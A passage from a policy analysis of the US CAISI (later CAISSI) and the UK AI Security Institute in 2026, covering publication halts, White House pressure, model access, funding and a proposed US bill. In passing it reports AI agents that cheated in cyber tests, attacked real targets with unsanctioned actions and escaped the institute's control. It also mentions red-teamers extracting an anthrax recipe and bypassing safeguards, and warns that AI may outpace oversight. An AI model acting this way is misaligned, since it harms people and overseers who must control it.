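CAISI published regularly until May. NIST lists CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and its agreements with OpenMined, a non-profit, and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies. Under the second agreement, CAISI would help evaluate AI products that the government is considering buying.

CAISI also produced two technical documents. NIST AI 800-4 collects current practices and difficulties in monitoring AI systems after release. NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to interpret their results. For example, if an AI model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, its score on those questions is exactly 70%. As an estimate of how it would do on other questions of the same kind, the score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. Two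 evaluators can therefore correctly report the same score with different uncertainty, depending on which of these quantities they are measuring.

In May, an announcement that CAISI would work with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI disappeared from its website. Transformer reported that the Commerce Department took it down without explanation. The Journal's sources said White House officials had told CAISI to remove it while they completed an executive order. Neither report establishes that the agreements themselves ended.

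President Trump signed that order on 2 June. It told the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. According to Senator Budd's office, the order also let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers. Companies could volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners.

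A week later the Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented the order. CAISI could continue testing and working with other agencies. The report cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. A White House spokeswoman did not deny it. She said that the whole administration was "working closely together" and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

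Security concerns can justify withholding some results, and the UK institute keeps its most sensitive tests secret too. But the Journal also described a struggle for control. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations, and some resented the order because they thought it gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Both security and the struggle for control may have contributed to the halt, and the reporting does not show which mattered more.

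OpenAI sided with CAISI, speaking to officials about preserving the institute's power. In a policy paper published the week before the Journal's report, the company also called for CAISI to have more money and responsibilities. Its support was partly self-interested, because OpenAI had worked with CAISI since 2024, whereas security officials less familiar with its products might judge a model risky and delay its release. A company may therefore defend a civilian testing body because it finds the body's decisions predictable, without necessarily wanting the body to be independent.

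### What still came out

Despite the halt, CAISI published two assessments in July, one of the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and another, released jointly with the UK institute on the 23rd, of Kimi K3. Both models are open-weight, so testers did not need a company's permission. The Journal did not quote the instruction to CAISI, and it is unclear whether the instruction exempted Chinese models or whether officials approved these two reports individually.

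The Kimi K3 assessment was also less specific about American models than the DeepSeek evaluation in May, which named GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6. On a test of exploiting flaws in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and GLM-5.2 24.4%, while "the leading U.S. models" averaged 76.2%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives these figures without naming the American models. Leaving out the names might have been a condition of publication, but the UK institute has also withheld companies' names in its own reports.

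The Kimi K3 assessment appears to be the last model evaluation that CAISI published before the Associated Press reported in November that the institute had stopped publishing research. How much the public lost is hard to judge. The halt changed little on the most sensitive subject, unreleased American models, because CAISI had not issued a separate report on one since the report on OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. The clearer loss is the series of comparisons between Chinese and American models, which academics and businesses had been using.

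NIST started another AI testing programme, the AI Technology Evaluation, soon after the Kimi K3 report. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, reported on 27 July that the programme would use exclusive data to grade models' performance in selected areas. NIST describes a "sequestered testbed", a test environment for researchers that is kept separate from outside systems and data. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the programme, rather than CAISI, so NIST as a whole was still free to evaluate AI in public. But NIST does not mention unreleased models or weapons risks in its short description, and the programme does not obviously replace CAISI's work on either.

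### What Congress asked

On 26 June Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". The Associated Press dates Congress's questions about the missing reports to August, after Budd's letter. The title of his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) is firmer than the letter, which accepted that the NSA should have a role and suggested that it and CAISI work together.

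Five Democratic senators wrote on 3 August to ask for an unclassified explanation of how the administration decided to limit access to advanced models, after it had restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's newest ones. They also complained that many questions remained about the testing framework that the June order required. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* notes that the White House had reportedly finished the framework on time but had not disclosed what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

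In his letter of 13 August, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the changes of director at CAISI, the removal of the company agreements from the website and the block on publication. He also asked how the department would manage the risks of Chinese open-weight models without a permanent director, how it would respond to the security weaknesses of Kimi K3, and whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

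The last question was awkward for the administration because its own AI Action Plan had told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat the Communist Party's claims and to publish the results "as appropriate". Khanna objected that such results had stopped appearing. The June instruction cannot fully explain this, because the DeepSeek evaluation of 1 May had already covered only ability and cost. CAISI may also have stopped running the propaganda tests, in which case it had no results to withhold. Khanna treats the missing results as a refusal to publish, but the evidence does not establish that.

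Khanna set a deadline of 1 September. Lutnick is not known to have replied publicly. In November the White House sent the Associated Press a general statement about American leadership instead of answering its specific questions about the institute.

The administration has also resisted disclosing how the testing framework works. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office declined to release key documents despite the agreement. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what role, if any, the framework gives CAISI.

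### "Super Intelligence"

On 29 September Trump signed an executive order adopting the term "super intelligence" for AI. *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState, quotes the order's opening section, in which the president declares that today's systems represent "not merely artificial intelligence, but a new era of Super Intelligence". Researchers normally reserve the term for a hypothetical system that far exceeds human ability in almost every field.

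NIST adopted the new term almost immediately. Its main web page on AI, which dates from 2017, had been retitled *Super intelligence* by 30 September 2026. By early November CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its NIST web page gives it the same role Lutnick did in 2025, as industry's main contact in government for testing and research, but with "AI" changed to "SI".

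The second renaming therefore seems to have changed less than the first, but its vague wording is a problem for an agency whose work is measurement. A reader who sees "super intelligence" in the title of a NIST document cannot tell whether the document concerns an ordinary chatbot or a system that nobody has built.

Also on 29 September, Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord, which may matter more to CAISSI than the day's other event. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee the work. None of these commitments gives a government institute a role. The administration has not said how it will monitor compliance.

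Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on civil rights and technology, asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies set up their own evaluations or hire outsiders. One answer is that a company can refuse to give CAISSI access but cannot replace it with a friendlier government institute. If the evaluator is private, the company can restrict its access or stop using it.

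Trump announced a new body, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force to Secure U.S. Lead* reports that it will coordinate the government's work on AI and answer directly to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. His deputies come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office.

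According to Hindustan Times, the Force has 120 days to report on AI risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. It will also consider whether companies should be legally required to tell the government about hacking and attempts to get round their safeguards. These subjects overlap heavily with CAISSI's work, but press reports, whose lists may be incomplete, name no members from CAISSI or NIST.

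Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, thinks the choice of Clayton and the Pentagon's Emil Michael presents model safety as a national security issue to be handled in secret. He thinks it also pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The Force's reported agenda includes civil liberties, but no one has reported that it must publish its findings.

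### The reported link to a White House office

The Associated Press reported on 8 November that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The claim comes from two former government officials who knew about the continuing discussions and spoke anonymously to protect current staff from reprisals. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) is the same article under the same reporter's name, so publication on several websites does not corroborate the claim.

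The published article does not identify the office, which could be the Super Intelligence Force, Cairncross's office or neither. It is also unclear whether staff had started reporting to it, what they were supposed to send, or whether the office could delay or edit a report. The headline states that staff "are reporting" to the White House, but the text mentions only a request. The White House neither confirmed nor denied it.

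On paper, CAISI answers to the director of NIST, who answers to the commerce secretary. Its informal ties to the White House can be hard to scrutinise even if nobody abuses them. If a White House official phones a tester and asks them to reconsider a paragraph, there may be no document for Congress or a court to request later. A formal reporting line would give the White House more open power over CAISI, but Congress and the courts could scrutinise it more easily.

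### What $10 million a year pays for

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. In July, Transformer put CAISI's funding for the year at about $15 million and the UK institute's at almost six times as much. The higher figure includes part of a $10 million loan that CAISI is spending over two years. At recent exchange rates, the UK institute's £66 million is about $88 million, which is 8.8 times CAISI's regular allocation and 5.9 times its total with the loan.

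The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, which Congress created to help agencies update their technology. GSA announced the award during Biden's presidency, in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). A third of CAISI's money in 2026 was therefore temporary funding that the previous administration had approved.

Running existing tests is fairly cheap. GPT-6 Astra's median successful run on the UK institute's hardest cyber range cost $429, so ten such runs would cost about $4,300. The specialists who design the tests, work out why a model failed and check that surprising results are real cost much more. If each cost $250,000 a year, including benefits and office costs, the whole allocation would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. On that budget, an institute can test most important new models with the tools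 it has, but it would struggle to build a range that takes five months or to repeat the UK's persuasion experiments with tens of thousands of paid participants.

CAISI could not fund much outside research either. The UK's Alignment Project has roughly $36 million, which is more than three years of CAISI's regular allocation.

Transformer found some evidence that the smaller budget affects results. The documents that OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by the UK institute but none found by CAISI. Companies decide what goes into these documents, so CAISI may have found vulnerabilities that they left out. CAISI found flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, which shows that its staff could do such work, but the UK institute has more than three times as many people to do it.

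### A way to be heard, or a threat to honest findings

Some people who commented on the Associated Press report thought that working more closely with the White House could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. There is a good case for expecting more prominence, which matters because a careful evaluation does little good if the people making the decision do not use it. In the months before July, the White House decided whether to restrict Anthropic's newest models and when OpenAI could release GPT-5.6. Transformer reports that CAISI had only a marginal part in these decisions, although its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model a few days before it went offline.

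The UK institute has a precedent in Jade Leung, who was its chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser at the same time. But the UK institute publishes many of its evaluations, so outsiders can compare the government's decisions with at least some of the evidence. If CAISSI advises the White House and publishes nothing, nobody outside government can tell whether officials followed its findings. Congress sets CAISSI's regular budget. The president can ask for more, but a bill to establish the institute in law would probably help its finances more than a sympathetic official would.

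The critics fear that officials could alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said the hope was for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy in the public interest. CAISI's staff could also face pressure to exaggerate risks. David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, has warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of new models, while Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted security to count for more. A report that a model is dangerous would strengthen their case against his.

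The interference reported so far concerns CAISI's leadership and its right to publish. None of the 2026 accounts describes an official changing a test result, telling researchers what to conclude or blocking a particular report because of its findings. CAISI has also published results that were inconvenient for the administration, such as the low cost of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2's resistance to known hijacking attacks.

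That distinction is real, but accurate reports can still mislead if officials choose which ones to publish. A complete ban on publishing evaluations withholds favourable and unfavourable results alike, whereas a ban with exceptions lets officials select what the public sees. If CAISI tested ten models and could publish only the five results that favoured American companies, every number might be correct and readers would still reach the wrong conclusion. There is no evidence that this has happened, but both exceptions in July were evaluations of Chinese models that trailed American ones.

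Joint work provides some protection, because American officials could not have changed a figure in the Kimi K3 assessment unless the UK institute agreed or failed to notice. CAISI's classified work, and any tests it runs alone and does not share, have no such check from outside the US government.

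## Access to models and pressure from Washington: the UK institute in 2026

The White House can stop CAISI from publishing because CAISI is part of the American government. The White House has no authority over the UK institute, but in September 2026 it also interrupted that institute's work by asking American companies to hold back their new models. This was possible because the UK institute gets unreleased models only when their developers choose to provide them.

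### How the institute obtains models

The arrangement for access to companies' models is older than the institute. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was unclear what the companies would share, and warned that without a legal framework they could influence how the government approached the safety of their own products.

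Companies still give the institute access to their models under voluntary agreements, some of them memoranda of understanding. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that only legislation could give the institute the power to compel access. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading companies.

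Google DeepMind's research agreement shows what a company may offer. The institute had tested the company's models since 2023, and in December 2025 the two signed a memorandum of understanding that went beyond testing. Google DeepMind announced that it would share proprietary models, data and ideas, and that the two teams would do research together and publish joint reports. They chose three subjects:

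- How to monitor the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.
- How a model can harm a user's wellbeing even while it follows instructions correctly.
- How AI may affect the economy, which they planned to study by simulating real work tasks.

The work on wellbeing is similar to the institute's companionship trial, which had to use an open-weight model. With a company's cooperation, researchers might be able to run such a study on a product that millions of people use. But a joint report gives the company more say than an ordinary test does, because both sides have to agree on the text. Google DeepMind did not explain in its announcement what would happen if the two sides disagreed about a result that reflected badly on its products. It also gave no rules on confidentiality or on how long it could take to review a draft.

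Little is public about the terms of the institute's other agreements. Staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to *AI oversight*, a September 2026 column in Mint. The institute also tells developers what it finds. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the aim was to find and fix vulnerabilities before many people use a system.

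Confidentiality can extend to the press. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times article carried by The Indian Express, describes how four of the institute's testers got a chatbot to produce a recipe for anthrax. The Times agreed not to name the chatbot, for safety reasons.

It is unclear whether a developer can demand changes to the institute's reports or can only correct errors and ask it to leave out dangerous details. A right to delay a report would be especially harmful, because a delay of a few weeks can mean that a finding is published after the model's release.

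At its best, the system works quickly. In April 2026 the institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

### Mythos 5.1 and the White House request

Washington began to restrict foreigners' access that summer. On 12 June the Commerce Department blocked foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline for everyone. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the block ended after some weeks, but that Mythos 5 returned only for US-based organisations the government had approved. The UK institute seems to have had an exception, because in late July it was running Mythos 5 in the tests that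 went wrong.

On 9 September, LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the UK institute. The Indian Express reported that the institute, in a letter published that month, wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, Mythos 5.1. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had not explained why it withheld the model. Both accounts can be true if Anthropic told the institute that it had excluded all foreign organisations but did not say why.

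Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about the report in the House of Commons. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help keep people safe. He did not address the missing model. The Cabinet Office said the institute continued to work closely with its industry partners, "including Anthropic", and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its public release.

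On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Politico cited a senior administration official and another person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The reported aim was to ensure American systems were secure before companies shared them with partners.

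A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. The British government said publicly only that the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, called this the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, though this time the decision was not Anthropic's alone.

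The security argument has some force, because an unreleased model is worth stealing and the UK institute had lost control of its own AI agents in July. However, none of these reports connects the request with that incident, and the institute had been testing American models for years.

It is also unclear how binding the request was. Politico described the White House as asking, but NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, another Bloomberg article, refers to a policy that "required White House approval first". The difference probably mattered little to the companies. The Commerce Department had shown in June that it could cut off Anthropic's foreign customers, and OpenAI had restricted the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol that month at the administration's request.

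The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give the institute early access to their models. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* described this as a sign of a softer American stance on international AI safety. The next day Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Telegraph wrote that Narayan had lobbied for the change, while Narayan partly credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers had talked with technology executives.

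### What the interruption delayed

The interruption lasted 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The White House must have made its request before Politico heard about it, and the date the institute next received a model is not public. The gap was longer for Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.1. More than a month passed between the first reports about it and Narayan's announcement, and he did not say whether the institute had received the model.

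Neither government has listed the tests that the interruption delayed. The institute had tested GPT-6 Astra in early September, so that model was not withheld entirely. Narayan named only one model, Gemini 4 Argon, from a company that the White House had not reportedly asked to withhold anything. The best evidence that OpenAI resumed cooperating is the institute's test of GPT-6.2 Astra, published on 1 December, because the institute ran that model without its cyber safeguards. Those results did not cover any Anthropic model.

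A 17-day delay would matter more in pre-release testing than in most research, because the testing has a deadline. If American agencies used the full 30 days that Trump's June order allows them before a release, and the UK institute could start only afterwards, it would receive the model on the same day as the public. The institute would lose its early access even though nobody had banned the companies from working with it.

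The interruption also showed that a good relationship with the developers is not enough to secure access. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, and even if they had wanted to share everything, the British government could not have protected them from the US government. Narayan's warning about relying on "someone else's technology" applies here, and a better memorandum with a company would not solve the problem.

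### New public money and the companies' credits

The White House request became public the week Burnham was promoting the institute at the United Nations in New York. He hoped Britain could act as an "honest broker" on AI and called for a single set of global principles and standards. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme". Burnham's proposal relied heavily on the institute's expertise, which depended on the access to models that Washington had just interrupted.

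At home, his government gave the institute more money. The institute already had an annual budget of about £66 million and had received £240 million from the government in 2025, enough for just over three and a half years at that rate. In May 2026, The New York Times put its total government backing at £360 million, which probably includes earlier funding. On 24 October, 12 days after Narayan's announcement, the government promised another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

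The reports do not say how many years the new money covers. Spread over three years, it would add £40 million a year and raise the annual budget by about 60%. The institute could then hire many more testers, buy more computers, and more easily refuse company money for both. It would still have no access to a model that a company chose to withhold.

The same package included £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will support the government's biosecurity work with up to £200 million in credits for their models, according to the newspaper Eastern Eye. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a life sciences company, will contribute expertise. The government will also spend £65 million on biological surveillance and medical countermeasures. This brings the public money to £165 million, less than the maximum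 face value of the credits.

These credits raise the same questions about real cost and future customers as the cloud credits for the Alignment Project, but they are much larger and pay for the donors' own models. The lab is also supposed to identify biological risks that may come from more powerful AI, which could include the donors' products. The government has said little about the lab's remit, so it is too early to know whether the lab will test those products itself or leave that to the institute.

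### The letter of 29 November

The institute's influence in Britain was clearest at the end of November. On Sunday the 29th its two directors wrote to Burnham about the growing use of AI to develop new AI, in a letter the institute published online (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). The next day Burnham quoted it to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and that afternoon his office published the four-page letter (AI Security Institute, 2026).

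According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the directors drew in their letter on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work, under human supervision, in 26% of research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was managing AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day's work at the start of the year. Anthropic had not yet recorded a fully autonomous process for developing new models.

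The directors' main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a more capable system, which then builds the next. They thought automation might speed up progress considerably as early as 2027. Their argument holds even if humans remain involved. A researcher whose agents do 48 hours of work in a day cannot check all of it, so the company has to give some of the checking to other AI systems. If those systems miss an error, it can affect the models the company builds next.

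According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the directors wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence" they would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham also quoted the directors' conclusion, about which they remained "highly uncertain", that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

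The directors gave reasons why progress might slow instead. Companies may run short of computing power or new training data, and AI systems may be unable to interpret ambiguous experimental results without help. They acknowledged that many of their figures came from the developers' own assessments. This is an important weakness because a company can define "most of the work" generously and may benefit from appearing to be ahead.

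The institute has measurements of its own that point in the same direction. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete by itself was doubling every eight months. By February the doubling time had fallen to under five months. At the first rate, task length grows about 2.8-fold a year, and at the second, more than fivefold. These figures concern hacking and do not directly measure how well AI can do AI research.

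The letter also exposed a limit of pre-release testing. Companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them. An institute that receives a model shortly before launch could discover a danger long after the company's research had begun to depend on that model.

### Planned voluntary standards

As a remedy, the directors proposed voluntary standards, which the institute planned to publish in draft within weeks. The drafts would cover how companies monitor their most advanced models, how open they are about automated research, and how they manage risk. At present each developer decides how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether it keeps to its own limits. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street promised details before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham wants the G20 to agree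 a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027.

The AI Security Institute had described this approach in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) on 12 October, the day Narayan announced that the institute was testing the newest models. It wrote that risks were now emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their systems. It wanted to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, but was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

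This is realistic for a body without legal powers, and companies may accept rules sooner if they have helped to write them. But the company that most needs a standard may be the least willing to follow it. Reporting on automated research would also require a company to disclose some of its most valuable secrets.

### Independence or influence

The letter's publication is good evidence of influence. Within a day of its date, the prime minister had used its conclusion to justify an international agreement and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The day before the letter, he had spoken to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. On 30 November Amodei said Anthropic would delay the next stage of developing its latest model by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is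 at an AI tipping point*. There is no evidence that the call or the letter caused the delay.

The evidence of independence is more mixed. The directors criticised the state of safety research at companies whose cooperation they need, and included doubts that a politician seeking a strong headline might have preferred to leave out. Anyone can compare the letter with what Burnham said, which is much more open than CAISSI's reported informal link to a White House office.

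But Burnham asked the institute to publish the letter, and its message supported a policy he wanted to promote. Nobody outside government can know whether he would have published a letter that called his plans inadequate or concluded that the danger was exaggerated. The publication therefore shows that the institute can criticise the industry in public when the prime minister agrees. A report that embarrassed ministers would be a better test of its independence from them.

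### Can the institute afford to criticise the companies?

Critics can point out that the institute has no statutory power to require access to models, which *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists as one of ten gaps. Because the institute expects to ask companies for future models, it has an obvious reason to be polite about their existing ones. The Cabinet Office's September statement gives this worry some support, because it praised the collaboration with Anthropic just after the company had reportedly withheld a model.

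The personal and financial ties are also close. Sunak, who founded the institute, later became an adviser to Anthropic. The UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* records that he met the company once while prime minister, at a roundtable. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, complained in a letter to Narayan, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), that Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic. Clifford intended to remain chair of ARIA, which helps to fund the Alignment Project, and Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest". Neither man works for the institute, and neither case shows that anyone softened a test result, but both make it harder for the public to trust that the government will treat Anthropic like any other company.

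The strongest evidence for the institute is what it has published. AISI reported vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, which no developer would choose as an advertisement. Its practice on naming companies has varied:

| Subject | Date | Did the institute name the model or company? |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards that an expert got past in about 10 minutes | December 2025 | No |
| Cheating in cyber tests | July 2026 | Yes |
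| American models compared with Kimi K3 | July 2026 | No |
| Agents that attacked real targets | August 2026 | Yes |
| Lack of access to Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | Yes |

The institute's August report attributed most of the unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which suggests that the institute was not too frightened to criticise its partners. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 within weeks of that report, but its statement that no organisation outside the United States had the model points to a general restriction rather than retaliation. There is no public evidence that a company has ever cut off the institute because of a critical finding.

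Companies also lose something if they refuse access. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (testers who act as attackers), told the New York Times that developers "actually strengthen their system with us". A favourable report from a government body is more convincing than a company's own, particularly now that Anthropic and OpenAI have admitted that their agents misbehaved. If one leading developer stopped cooperating while its rivals continued, customers and MPs would want to know why.

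The evidence does not support the claim that the institute cannot criticise companies. A more likely problem is that it limits its criticism in ways outsiders cannot see, for example by leaving out a company's name or waiting until a flaw is fixed. A company could also give it less time with a model, or a version that is harder to test, without openly refusing access. The institute could address some of these doubts by publishing its agreements, without trade secrets, and by stating in each report how long it had the model and whether the developer asked for changes.

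Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute should also do more work that does not depend on early access. They suggest helping British companies become trusted testers of AI and setting requirements for testing AI used in critical infrastructure, such as power and water supplies. The institute could do much of this with models already on sale. It would still need developers' cooperation to study the automated research described in its letter, because that research happens inside their companies.

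## Laws and funding rules that could protect a state research agenda

Neither institute has a founding statute. Peter Kyle changed the British institute's remit in a speech, and Howard Lutnick changed the American one's in a press statement. An obvious remedy is to put the next version into law, but that law could protect an institute's existence and give it access to models without protecting its budget or letting it publish what it finds.

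### What the American bill would fix

Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363) on 18 June 2026 with four original co-sponsors, including Valerie Foushee, a Democrat (U.S. Congress, 2026). In January, he had argued for making CAISI permanent, saying it was "unhealthy" for each administration to create a new agency, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported this but wanted CAISI to concentrate on technical standards, while Obernolte put more weight on testing models. A law that secures CAISI could therefore also narrow its work.

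The table is based on the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version the committee took up in June.

| Subject | What the bill would fix | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The commerce secretary "shall establish" a Center for AI Security and Innovation within NIST | The law would expire after five years |
| Director | The secretary appoints a qualified person within three months | No fixed term and no limit on dismissal |
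| Tests of American models | A process for voluntary agreements with companies | A company could refuse |
| Publication | The director "may" publish evaluations | No duty to publish |
| Companies' information | The centre needs a company's consent to publish it | A company could keep it secret indefinitely |
| Role in policy | The director takes part in White House discussions between agencies on AI | Officials could ignore the advice |

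The bill would not have protected Collin Burns, the director whom the White House removed in April after four days, because the secretary could still dismiss a director at any time. It might have made the later halt to publication harder to impose, because Congress would have assigned the decision to publish specifically to the director. An official who told CAISI to stop would have been asking the director to give up that legal discretion. A director with no job security might well agree, and the bill has no penalty for the official who asks.

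The rule on companies' information covers anything a company shares with the centre for a test. This clearly includes internal documents, but the bill does not settle whether it includes the results of testing a model the company supplied. A developer that disliked a result could argue that the rule covers it. Congress could prevent that dispute by stating that the centre owns its findings and may publish them once it has removed trade secrets.

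Two less prominent clauses would help researchers. One would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council, and the other would let the centre share information and exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except those in hostile countries. The second clause would give the joint tests with Britain a firmer legal basis but would not require anyone to continue them.

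### Twenty million dollars or a hundred

The bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice what CAISI receives now. But Congress would still have to appropriate the money in a separate law each year, and it could provide less or nothing. The authorisation could also outlast the centre. If the bill had become law in December 2026, the centre would have expired in December 2031, about two months into the last year of authorised funding.

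When the committee debated the bill on 25 June, Obernolte called his own figure of $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Brian Babin, the Republican chairman, favoured a larger sum but did not want it to "undermine future progress on the bill". FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the committee, would have supported the $100 million. At recent exchange rates, $100 million is slightly more than the UK institute's £66 million a year, and $20 million is less than a quarter of the UK figure.

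Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the bill's limit on specialist staff. The bill lets the secretary appoint up to 15 technical experts outside the normal civil service rules and pay them as much as the vice-president earns. Ordinary staff do not count towards the 15, but the experts who can test an advanced model are the hardest to recruit at ordinary government pay, and a limit fixed in law would be difficult to raise quickly. Kratsios told the committee in July that the government needed to attract such people for temporary "tours of duty", which would take money.

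According to the House Science Committee, members adopted amendments adding research topics on standards for AI agents, how models reach their answers, and trends in AI systems that do AI research. Foushee withdrew a proposal for assessments of child safety. By listing subjects, Congress gives a director some protection when a minister dislikes one of them, but it also sets part of the agenda itself.

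### The bill after the elections

The committee approved H.R. 9363 by 29 votes to none. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action after that vote. The bill will lapse if Congress has not passed it by 3 January 2027, when a new Congress begins.

A similar bill has already stalled. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists committee approval in September 2024 as the bill's last action, although Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had endorsed it. The centre it proposed could test companies' products only with their permission, so they had little reason to object.

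In November 2026, Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported later that month that Obernolte still hoped to pass his summer AI bill before the new Congress met. Vedomosti's description of the bill, which includes $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, matches a broader draft that Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan issued in June, not H.R. 9363. The broader draft would also stop states from regulating the development of frontier models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

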